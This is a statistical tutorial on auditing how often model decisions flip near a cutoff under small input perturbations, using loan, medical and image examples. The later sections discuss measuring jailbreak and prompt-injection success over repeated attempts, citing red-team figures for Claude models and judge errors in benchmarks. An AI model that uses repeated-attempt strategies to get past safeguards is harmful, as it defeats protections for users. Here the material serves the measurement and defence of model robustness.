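The 15 points are as much a matter of choice as a τ of 0.05 would be, but an organisation can know its review budget. A bank whose loan officers have time for 100 applications in every 1,000 has a good reason to define the nearest 10% as borderline. The method needs true labels to measure the error rate, and the bank has none for the applicants it refused. The threshold is also specific to the system for which it was chosen. With the threshold fixed, about 40% of a single BERT model's errors went unreviewed, compared with about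 15% of the full ensemble's.

### The range of reasonable cutoffs

When reasonable people could choose different cutoffs, a case is borderline if those cutoffs would lead to different decisions about it. For this situation, medical statisticians use decision curve analysis, which evaluates a prediction model over a range of cutoffs.

Vickers and colleagues explain it with men who may need a prostate biopsy. A doctor who recommends a biopsy when the risk of aggressive cancer is at least 10% is accepting up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. At each cutoff p, the method calculates

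net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × p/(1 − p).

In their example, 10% of the men have aggressive cancer, and a simple test detects 40% of those cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Among 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 needless biopsies. At a 10% cutoff, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0. At a 5% cutoff, the test's net benefit is 0.035, but biopsying everyone is better, with a net benefit of 0.053.

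The conclusion therefore depends on the cutoff, and the analyst must decide which cutoffs to consider. Vickers and colleagues stop their graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95 but interprets only a range set in advance, 0.05 to 0.30. A cutoff of 0.05 treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a cutoff of 0.30 treats it as about 2.3 times as bad.

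An auditor can use such a range as the borderline band. If the working cutoff is 10% and reasonable cutoffs run from 5% to 20%, the band extends 5 points below the cutoff and 10 points above it, so the auditor should state both limits instead of a single τ. For the bank, a cutoff of p makes sense if a default costs p/(1 − p) times as much as a repaid loan earns. The band from 0.45 to 0.55 covers lenders who put that ratio between 0.82 and 1.22.

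This gives τ a meaning outside the model, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 55% of applicants who score 0.55 would repay. The range can also be much wider than a conventional band. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.70 as clinically realistic. With a cutoff of 0.5, that range would make τ 0.20, four times the 0.05 they use to count borderline patients.

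### Separate bands or one common set

When an auditor compares two models using a separate borderline band for each, the comparison shows how stable each model is on its own borderline cases. This is useful to a bank that will send those cases to its loan officers. But the two bands contain different people, so the difference between the models' rates reflects both the models and the applicants.

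Separate bands also need a common rule for their width, and the choice of rule can change which model has the higher band flip rate. With τ = 0.05, the retrained loan model had the lower rate, 12% compared with 22% for the old model. Its scores are three times as dense near the cutoff, so its nearest 100 applications all lie within about 0.017 of the cutoff. If those applications are evenly spread, the formula gives a flip rate of about 30%, higher than the old model's 22%. Using the same share of applications for each band agrees here with the overall flip rates, 3.6% for the retrained model and 2.4% for the old one, because both bands then have the same number of applications and contain most of the flips.

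Testing both models on the same applications lets the auditor check case by case which model flipped. But the choice of applications can favour one model. Suppose models A and B are equally stable, and each flips 23% of the 100 applications in its own band and 2% of those somewhat farther out. Only 40 applications are borderline for both. On A's band, A flips 23 decisions and B flips about 10 (23% of the 40 shared applications and 2% of the other 60), so B looks more than twice as stable, while on B's band A does.

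The union of the two bands treats the models alike. It has 160 applications, and each model flips about 24 of them, or 15%. But adding a third model changes the set, and therefore the flip rates of the first two. A set chosen without using any of the models, such as applications on which human loan officers disagreed, avoids that problem but may contain few cases near either model's decision threshold. Whichever set the auditor uses, the size of each band and the number of cases they share help a reader interpret the comparison.

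### The cost in precision

A narrow band leaves few cases for estimating the flip rate. In the synthetic test set that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, 72 of the 2,000 patients (3.6%) were in the band. If 20% of them flip, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/72), or 4.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either way, from 11% to 29%. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 246 borderline cases, which would require a test set of roughly 6,800 patients.

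Economists face a similar trade-off in regression discontinuity designs, which estimate the effect of a policy by comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) explains that a narrower window (or "bandwidth") usually reduces bias, because it contains only observations close to the cutoff, but increases variance, because it contains fewer observations. According to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), researchers have replaced ad hoc windows with rules that calculate a width from the data, most often by minimising squared bias plus variance.

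Those rules can exclude a lot of data, and Fitzgerald's slides tell researchers to expect to lose more than half of their observations. The calculated width is also only an estimate. In a medical example in *The moment is here* (2025), where the cutoff was an immune cell count, the 95% interval for the best width ran from about 78 to 150 cells per microlitre.

An auditor can't use the formulas unchanged, because they are designed to estimate the value exactly at the cutoff, where symmetric score shifts flip about half of the decisions for any model. In an audit, the bias that matters comes from including applicants outside the group of interest. If the bank wants to know about the applicants its officers review, who score from 0.45 to 0.55, a band from 0.40 to 0.60 gives a more precise estimate, but for a wider group.

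What does carry over is the habit of repeating the analysis at half and double the chosen width. For the old loan model, with the 50-case figure taken from the normal formula, the results are:

| τ | Applications | Flips | Band flip rate | 95% error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 50 | 17 | 34% | 13 points |
| 0.05 | 100 | 22 | 22% | 8 points |
| 0.10 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 4.5 points |

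The intervals at 0.05 and 0.10 both include the 15% pass mark, so with only 1,000 applications neither verdict is secure.

Economists read such a table differently. In *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) estimate the effect of electing an Islamic mayor on schooling. They prefer a window of elections won or lost by up to 17.2 percentage points, and repeat the analysis at 11.6, 23.3 and 34.5. The estimates are broadly consistent, though at 11.6 the confidence interval is longer and includes zero. They find this reassuring, but warn that results from windows far from the best one mostly reflect the mechanics of the method. In a flip audit, that warning applies at every width, because the band flip rate normally falls as the band widens. The number of flips is more informative, and here it rises only from 22 to 24 when the band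 doubles in width.

### Fixing the band before counting flips

An auditor who chooses τ after seeing the flips can report a flip rate of 34%, 22% or 12% for the same model. *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2014) shows that even honest researchers who try several windows and report one will have confidence intervals that are too narrow. The paper's simplest case is an average of the observations inside a window, which is how a band flip rate is calculated. If the widest window is three times the narrowest, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value for the chosen window only about 80% of the time.

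Their remedy is to multiply the standard error by about 2.6 instead of 1.96. For the band of 72 cases, the margin of error rises from 9 points to 12. This corrects only for sampling error. The interval is valid for the rate in the chosen band, but an auditor who chose a wide band to get a low rate would still be reporting on easier cases. The better safeguard is to fix τ, or the rule for calculating it, before running any perturbation. The auditor can count the cases in a given band from the unperturbed scores alone.

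The band should also come from those unperturbed scores. The mistake of using perturbed scores is easy to miss because both methods give the same flip rate on average when cases lie evenly around the cutoff and shifts are symmetric. The rates can differ greatly for a confident model. Suppose none of the 1,000 applications scores between 0.45 and 0.55, and a large perturbation moves 40 of them into that range, with 20 of the 40 crossing the cutoff. A band based on the perturbed scores has a flip rate of 50%, although none of those applicants was borderline before the perturbation. The cases in such a band also change with ε, so the auditor can't vary the perturbation size while keeping the cases the same.

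## Choosing the size and kind of perturbation

After fixing the band, the auditor has to choose the perturbation, which affects the band flip rate as much as τ does. A number alone does not specify a perturbation. A "5% perturbation" of a loan application could mean a 5% error in the stated income, noise equal to 5% of the spread of incomes across all applicants, or a change to 5% of the words in a covering letter. Each would move the score by a different amount.

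### Pixels, columns and words

For images, the usual units measure the distance between the original and altered pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1:

| Changes to the four pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
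| +0.06, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An ℓ2 limit of 0.06 allows both changes, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 allows only the first. The two measures differ more in larger images. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so researchers write ℓ∞ sizes as fractions such as 8/255, a common choice. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of only 2.3/255 in every value, or a change of half the range in a single value.

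*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) expresses perturbation size as a percentage of each column's standard deviation, because the columns of a table have different units. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, a 5% perturbation adds random noise with a standard deviation of $1,500. That is 7.5% of income for somebody who earns $20,000 and 1% for somebody who earns $150,000. The 2% error in the loan audit, by contrast, was proportional to each applicant's income.

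Even when the unit is fixed, the way noise is added affects how far predictions move. Prakash R and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which adds less noise where many cases have similar values. On data about Taiwanese credit-card customers, with both versions set to 5%, the adaptive noise moved predictions only about 30% as far as the plain noise did. Predictions also moved 10% to 15% less when the plain noise was independent in each column than when it tended to shift related columns together, such as the bills for successive months.

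Noise scaled to a column's standard deviation doesn't suit whole numbers or categories well. If the number of late payments has a standard deviation of 1, a value with 5% noise added almost always rounds back to the original number, because changing it takes a draw about ten times the noise's standard deviation. Prakash R and colleagues enlarged the noise for such columns. For categories such as marital status, they defined distance as the difference in average outcome and allowed only combinations that occur in the training data. The kind of perturbation affected which model looked stable. Of the three models, boosted decision trees had the predictions that moved most under small changes to the numerical columns and least under changes to the categories.

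For text, a common unit is the share of words edited, which doesn't measure changes in meaning. In a 20-word question, deleting "not" and replacing "big" with "large" are both 5% edits, but the deletion can reverse the right answer, while the replacement usually changes nothing. The unit is also coarse for short questions, since the smallest possible edit to an eight-word question is 12.5%.

A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning, so the share of words edited is a poor measure of the perturbation's size. An auditor can score the similarity of two wordings with a separate language model, but then the measured size depends on that model. It is simpler to report separate results for typing errors, word substitutions and paraphrases.

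### The variation that inputs already have

A defensible range of perturbation sizes starts at the amount that inputs vary in real use. If changes smaller than this flip many of the model's decisions, ordinary variation will flip many after deployment too.

Repeated measurements are one way to estimate the measurement error in an input. Suppose two clerks independently enter applicants' incomes from the same documents, and the differences between their entries have a standard deviation of 2.8%. The variance of a difference between two independent errors is twice the variance of one error, so a single entry has a standard deviation of 2.8%/√2, or about 2%. This estimate is a minimum because the comparison misses any error that both clerks share, such as a mistake on the payslip.

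For a chatbot, the auditor can search the logs for pairs of user messages that ask the same thing in different words, and measure how much they differ. Somebody has to check the pairs, because people often change a question's meaning when they rephrase it after a bad answer.

The right size can also differ from case to case. Scher and Trügler tested a model that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport will fall below 10 km. Their weather data include ten alternative estimates of the conditions at each hour. They used the spread of these estimates to calculate how uncertain each variable was at that hour and which errors tended to occur together. For many hours, perturbations of this size almost never changed the prediction, and the chance of a change did not exceed 50% at any hour.

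Scher and Trügler also explain why the distance to the nearest input with a different decision can't replace this calculation. Suppose the bank approves only applicants who have both enough income and enough savings, and two applicants are equally far from the nearest refusal. The first is one standard deviation of measurement error above the income limit and far above the savings limit, so random errors lead to a refusal 16% of the time. The second is one standard deviation above both limits, so random errors lead to a refusal 29% of the time (1 − 0.84²) if the errors in income and savings are independent.

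### The point where the right answer changes

The largest perturbation should be too small to change the right answer. Prakash R and colleagues point out that a good model should respond to a large change in an important input, and that a model whose predictions stay flat may have failed to learn from the data. A low flip rate can therefore be a bad sign when perturbations exceed this limit.

Human raters can find how much text or an image can be altered before the right answer changes. They should see the altered input without the original, so that the original doesn't influence them. Suppose the raters disagree with the recorded answer for 4% of unaltered questions, 5% when typing errors affect one word in twenty, 6% at one word in ten and 15% at one word in five. The increases to 5% and 6% could be noise unless the sample is large, so altering one word in ten is defensible and altering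 one in five is too much. The sample should include plenty of borderline cases, because a smaller edit may be enough to change the right answer for these than for easy ones.

Raters can't tell from an application whether somebody will repay a loan, so the bank would have to check in its past records how much repayment rates differ between otherwise similar applicants whose incomes are, say, 5% apart.

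The two limits can also be reversed, with ordinary variation large enough to change the apparent right answer. This happens when a clinic's everyday photographs are so blurred that specialists disagree about the diagnosis. Some flips are then unavoidable, and the clinic needs a better camera more than it needs a more stable model.

### Random noise and the worst case

Random testing estimates how often random perturbations of a certain kind would change a decision. In worst-case testing, the auditor looks for any permitted perturbation that changes the decision. Worst-case testing is appropriate when someone may be trying to make the model fail.

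A worst-case perturbation can shift a model's score far more than a random one of the same ℓ∞ size. Suppose the score changes by s for each unit of change in any of the 3,072 values of a small photograph. If every value moves by ε in the most harmful direction, the score shifts by 3,072 × ε × s. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is √3,072 × ε × s, or about 55 × ε × s. The worst shift is therefore about 55 times the typical random one.

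Worst-case error never falls as ε grows. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a case that fails at the smaller size must fail at the larger one. Error under random perturbations usually rises too, but it can fall. For example, a decision tree might wrongly refuse applicants with incomes between $40,000 and $40,500 and approve those just outside that range. If an applicant earns $39,500, a random change spread evenly over ±$1,000 leads to a refusal 25% of the time. With changes of up to ±$4,000, the chance is only about 6%, because most of them miss the range. A worst-case test counts this applicant as a failure at both sizes.

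The auditor can rarely try every perturbation, so worst-case results come from a search. A weak search misses some harmful perturbations, which makes the model look more robust than it is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one CIFAR-10 classifier, a three-step search at 16/255 left 6.9% of the originally correct predictions unchanged, while AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger searches, left 0.01%. If the measured worst-case error falls as ε rises, the search has certainly missed some harmful perturbations. The auditor can prevent such a fall by counting every harmful perturbation found at a smaller size towards the larger sizes as well.

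### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Random testing requires a noise distribution, and the real one is often unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore search for a harmful distribution within a flexible family. They train a small network to choose the parameters of a mixture of bell-shaped distributions so that the noise reduces the classifier's margin for the correct answer. They draw low-resolution noise from this mixture, enlarge it to the size of the image and compress it to stay within ε. After training, they freeze the mixture and draw fresh noise for the test images.

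These are their results for one classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the percentage of originally correct predictions that stay correct.

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned noise, same distribution for every image | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned noise, depends on the true label | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Learned noise, depends on the image | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
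| Learned noise, depends on both | 96.8 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| Worst case, ten-step search | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.05 |

With an error limit of 5%, the classifier passes at all three sizes under uniform noise. It passes only at 4/255 under label-dependent noise, and at none of the three sizes under worst-case perturbations.

Wang and colleagues prove that robustness under the most harmful distribution in a family lies between worst-case robustness and robustness under any fixed distribution in that family. If the family is unrestricted, it includes distributions that always produce the worst perturbation, so the measure equals worst-case robustness. The auditor therefore still has to choose which distributions to allow.

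The harm done by the learned noise also depends on how well the search finds harmful distributions. Noise that may depend on the image has more freedom than noise with one distribution for all images, so the most harmful image-dependent noise should do at least as much damage. At 16/255, however, the image-dependent noise found by the search left 84.2% of predictions correct, compared with 73.3% for the shared distribution. The search must have missed more harmful distributions, so 84.2% overestimates the minimum share of correct predictions. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower estimates.

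### Planting the easiest failures

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for cases that fail under small perturbations by planting them in the training data. They select training images that a reference model almost misclassifies and falsely label each one with the reference model's second choice. These images, called canaries, make up 1% of the training set in the main test. After training, Jung and Szyller keep the canaries whose false label the model has learned and search for a perturbation that restores the true label.

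They tried this on three training methods designed to resist worst-case perturbations. For the first, Madry adversarial training, a conventional attack at 8/255 changed 36.8% of ordinary correct predictions, but the search restored the true label for 91.1% of the learned canaries. Even at 4/255, the search restored 61.1% of them.

| Training method | Conventional attack success | Canaries that learned the false label | Learned canaries restored | Restored, as a share of all canaries |
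|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Jung and Szyller emphasise that the methods look alike under the conventional attack but differ widely on learned canaries. Much of that difference depends on the denominator, since Madry and TRADES are almost equal when measured as a share of all canaries.

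The 91.1% does not estimate how often ordinary images fail. The canaries started near the boundary, and the search pushes each one back towards what the picture shows, which is probably easier than pushing an ordinary image away from it. Jung and Szyller say the audit does not describe an average case. The audit also requires control of the training data and a new training run, so an outside auditor with only a finished model can't use it.

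### The number of attempts as the size

Attacks on language models often have no natural distance. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a harmful request can keep trying, so the number of attempts, k, is a useful measure of size. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. A model that resists 99% of single attempts will therefore probably fail against somebody who tries 100 times.

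This calculation needs the p of one particular request. Auditors usually have an average over many requests, and putting the average into the formula gives too high a figure whenever p varies. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 1%, but even unlimited attempts can't raise the share of requests that succeed above 10%. More generally, repeated attempts add little for requests that already succeed easily, and they can't make up for requests that almost never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows p to vary according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average p is α/(α + β), and the formula becomes

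1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

The table compares three cases with the same average. The last uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so most requests have a very small p and a few have a much larger one.

| Attempts per request | Every p is 1% | One request in ten has p = 10% | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
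| 100 | 63% | 10% | 22% |

The simple formula is correct for the average if every attempt uses a newly drawn request, because the attempts are then not all used on one request whose outcome rarely changes. It gives the chance of at least one failure across unrelated requests, which is different from the chance of failure over repeated attempts at the same request.

Published results show the same slowdown. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, instructions hidden in material Claude Opus 4.5 was reading succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The simple formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but its prediction of 99% for 100 attempts is much too high.

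The February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its testing of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 also gives rates at several attempt counts. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, the success rate against an agent that operated a graphical interface was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, the rate was 0% over 200 attempts, so the attempt count means little without the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every such test it includes.

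An auditor can choose k, like ε, based on real use. If a service suspends accounts after 20 refused requests, 20 attempts is a natural value of k to test, along with a larger value for attackers who open several accounts.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Two success rates may come from different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another. Their main example is an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. A request with a p = 1% chance of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so we can't tell from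 the two rates which method is more effective.

Even with equal attempt counts, success rates over many attempts aren't interchangeable with single-attempt rates. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings of Llama 2, an older language model. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At low temperatures, most requests had a p close to zero. Higher temperatures lowered p for many requests but raised it for others that had been near zero, and 49 attempts were then enough for a success.

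Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are valid. Limiting attempts helps with the first condition, though how a method uses its attempts also matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one attack method led another by 32 percentage points on the same model under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 points when they limited both to five responses per request. They had also changed how the first method organised its search, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

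The validity of the measurement depends partly on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. If the true success rate is a, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

(share of true successes that the judge detects) × a + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − a).

Suppose the true success rate, a, is 50% for two models. On the first model, a judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the first looks much less safe.

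More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it mistakes 1% of harmless responses for successes, and these errors are independent, it will report a success for 63% of requests after 100 attempts even if the model never complies. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times in the original wording. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases reported a success for every request, while a language model that assessed the answers' content did so for half.

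The requests themselves need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, taken from a published test set, with the company policy they were meant to violate. Answering would have been a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven, and acceptable for two.

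## Running the grid and finding where the conclusion stops holding

The band widths and perturbation sizes form a grid. The auditor measures the flip rate in every cell and looks for the settings at which the verdict changes.

### The plan

Before perturbing any input, the auditor writes down the claim, the pass mark, the grid's cells and the main cell, whose result will be the headline figure. For the old loan model, the claim could be that fewer than 25% of borderline decisions flip. The main cell could be τ = 0.05 with income errors of up to 2%, if loan officers already review applications in that band and 2% is a realistic clerical error. Halving and doubling each setting gives a grid of nine cells, with bands of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10 and errors of up to 1%, 2% and 4%.

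The plan also needs a rule for unusable outputs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably three language models write the commands that operate other software. Malformed commands made up 30% of the failures of the smaller of two Llama models, but less than 1% of the failures of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper counted malformed commands as wrong answers; discarding them would have made the smaller Llama model look more reliable than it was.

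### The cell with no perturbation

The auditor adds a column to the grid for a perturbation size of zero, runs the unchanged inputs twice, and counts the flips. The batching experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* used this control. Running each text on its own a second time produced no flips, so all 62 flips in the batched run came from batching.

The repeat run has to use the same conditions as the perturbed runs, because numerical noise can depend on details such as batch size and text length. In one of the paper's tests, batches of 32 changed the margin at about 55% of positions when the texts were 256 tokens long, and at none when they were 384 tokens long. Batches of 8 or 16 still produced noise at 384 tokens. A perturbation that lengthens the input could therefore introduce or remove this noise.

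Longer answers also give small differences more time to grow. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) counted how many verdicts changed with the batch size when probes, which are small classifiers, read a language model's internal activity. No verdicts changed with 32-bit numbers, but with a common 16-bit format, 0.14% changed at the end of the prompt and 3.6% after the model had written 20 tokens. Where both runs had written the same tokens, only 0.28% changed, so most of the increase came from runs whose text had diverged.

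If some decisions flip even when the inputs are unchanged, subtracting that flip rate understates the effect of the perturbation. Suppose 1.0% of loan decisions flip between two identical runs and 2.4% flip when the auditor also perturbs the incomes. For normal shifts, the overall flip rate is proportional to σ, and the variances of independent shifts add. The perturbation alone would therefore flip about √(2.4² − 1.0²) = 2.2% of decisions, whereas subtraction gives 1.4%.

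Variation between reruns and variation between rewordings also need to be measured in the same unit. Chen and colleagues put 150 questions to each model ten times at temperature 0, and each model got between 0.7% and 2.7% of them right in some runs and wrong in others. They then tried four harmless rewordings, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools provided, and reported 11 to 58 times as much variation between rewordings as between reruns. But they calculated the standard deviation for reruns from a model's accuracy over all 150 questions, and the one for rewordings from single answers. Averaging over 150 questions shrinks a standard deviation by a factor of about 12, so much of the reported gap comes from the difference in units.

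Their correlations and standard deviations can be converted into the share of individual answers that differ. For the smaller Llama model, that share is about 0.1% between two reruns and 2.7% between two rewordings, so rewording still has a large effect. For the larger Llama model, both shares are about 1%, so the test gives no sign that rewording matters more than rerunning.

A repeat run measures the model's randomness, but an audit of one specific change also needs a comparison with other harmless changes. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is weak evidence that the model responds to gender in particular. Yang and colleagues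 recommend comparing against paraphrases that change about as many tokens as the edit being tested.

### Nested perturbations and stored scores

Each larger perturbation should contain the smaller one. A heavier text perturbation keeps every edit from the lighter version and adds more. For incomes, the auditor can draw one random number between −1 and +1 for each applicant and multiply it by 1%, 2% and 4%. Each applicant's income then moves in the same direction at all three sizes, so differences between the cells come from the size of the error rather than a new random draw.

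Nesting also makes the comparison between sizes more precise. Suppose 20 of 100 borderline decisions flip at the smaller size, and the same 20 plus 10 others flip at the larger size. The standard error of the 10-point difference is 3.0 points, compared with 6.1 points for two separate samples of 100 applications.

The auditor should store every score from before and after perturbation, along with its case and random draw. The band depends only on the original scores, so the auditor can calculate the flip rate for any τ without running the model again. For 1,000 applications, the loan grid takes 5,000 model runs: 1,000 for the original inputs, 1,000 for the repeat and 1,000 for each of the three perturbation sizes. A fourth perturbation size would add another 1,000 runs.

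Because testing more band widths takes little compute, the auditor can also go beyond the planned grid and plot the flip rate against τ as a continuous curve. This curve helps locate where a verdict changes, but the headline figure should still come from the main cell in the plan.

### Resampling cases instead of cells

The nine cells of the loan grid overlap: cells with the same τ contain the same applicants, and each wider band includes everyone in the narrower ones. Treating the cells as nine independent experiments would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

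The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, can account for this overlap. The auditor draws 1,000 applications at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all the stored scores for each one. The auditor recalculates all nine flip rates from this sample and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a cell's values give its confidence interval. If τ comes from a rule such as "the nearest 10% of cases", the auditor reapplies the rule in each sample.

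Yang and colleagues do the same with two conditions, evaluating the gender swap and the paraphrase on the same randomly drawn questions. When cases are related, the auditor should draw whole groups. Some of the French reading questions used by Yu and colleagues share a passage, so their bootstrap draws passages and includes all the questions for each one.

### A small grid with French questions

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues covers seven tasks and has 4,200 triplets, each consisting of a French question, a lightly edited version and a heavily edited version. The light edit removes apostrophes from 2.5% of the words, removes accents from 5%, or adds typing errors to 5%. The heavy edit keeps those changes and doubles the share of words affected. Three people with at least upper-intermediate French reviewed a random 210 triplets and 26 that an automatic check had flagged or failed to assess,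 and the project replaced only four. However, the reviewers could see the original question, which may have made the edited versions easier to understand.

Yu and colleagues tested six models on 3,360 of the triplets and sorted each model's originally correct answers into four equal groups by margin. Taking either the lowest quarter or all correct answers as the band gives a grid of two widths by two perturbation sizes for each model. Their counts imply these rates of flips from right to wrong:

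| Model | Lowest quarter, light edits | Lowest quarter, heavy edits | All correct answers, light edits | All correct answers, heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.7% | 11.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.1% | 10.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.4% | 21.6% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.5% | 11.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

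With a pass mark of 12%, five of the six models pass with light edits when the band is the lowest quarter of correct answers, but only three pass with heavy edits. All six pass at both edit levels if the band includes every correct answer.

At both levels, the lowest quarter had the highest flip rate in every model and contained between 63% and 97% of the flips from right to wrong. In five models, its share of these flips fell when the edits became heavier, which fits the idea that larger shifts reach cases farther from the boundary. The exception was Qwen3-32B, where the share rose from 92% to 94%.

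When every changed answer is counted, heavy edits also caused more flips than light ones in all six models. Doubling the number of edited words raised the flip rate by between 39% and 58%. The rate may have less than doubled because the edits partly cancel out. If each edit moved the margin by an independent random amount, doubling the number of edits would multiply σ by √2, an increase of about 41%.

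Other findings depended on how heavy the edits were. With heavy edits, typing errors caused the largest loss of accuracy in all six models. With light edits, Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy to missing apostrophes (0.36 percentage points) than to typing errors (0.18 points). Gemma-3-27B lost fewer correct answers to heavy typing errors (a net 12 out of 1,120) than to light ones (a net 18), although the heavy versions contained all the light errors. Chance could easily explain that difference.

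### Claiming that the model passes in every cell

Suppose the bank wants to claim that the true band flip rate is below 25% in all nine cells. The auditor tests each cell separately at the usual 5% level and makes the claim only if all nine tests succeed. Berger (1980) proposed this method for inspecting products in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. In his example, a buyer accepts an upholstery fabric only if it passes a separate test for each of nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The method is now known as the intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to a 1982 article by Berger.

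The 5% level needs no correction for running nine tests. If the claim is false, at least one cell has a true flip rate of 25% or more. The auditor can then make the false claim only if that cell passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds however closely the cells are related, so they can share applicants.

The error rate is close to 5% only in the worst case, when one cell lies exactly at the pass mark and the others are far below it. Usually it is much lower. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests that should both fail, where the chance that both succeed is 0.05², or 0.25%.

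Because the claim requires all nine cells to pass, a stable model may fail to qualify for it. If each cell has a 90% chance of passing and the cells are independent, the chance that all nine pass is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Sharing applicants between cells usually raises that figure, but the auditor can't count on a particular increase. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore adjusts the chance of missing a true result instead of the significance level. To guarantee an overall 90% chance of success, the auditor allows each cell a miss rate of 10%/9, or 1.1%. This requires about 1.8 times as many borderline cases per cell as a 10% miss rate.

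The narrowest band is usually the hardest to pass because it has the fewest cases as well as the highest flip rate:

| Borderline cases | Most flips that show a rate below 25% | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 100 | 17 | 17% |
| 200 | 39 | 19.5% |

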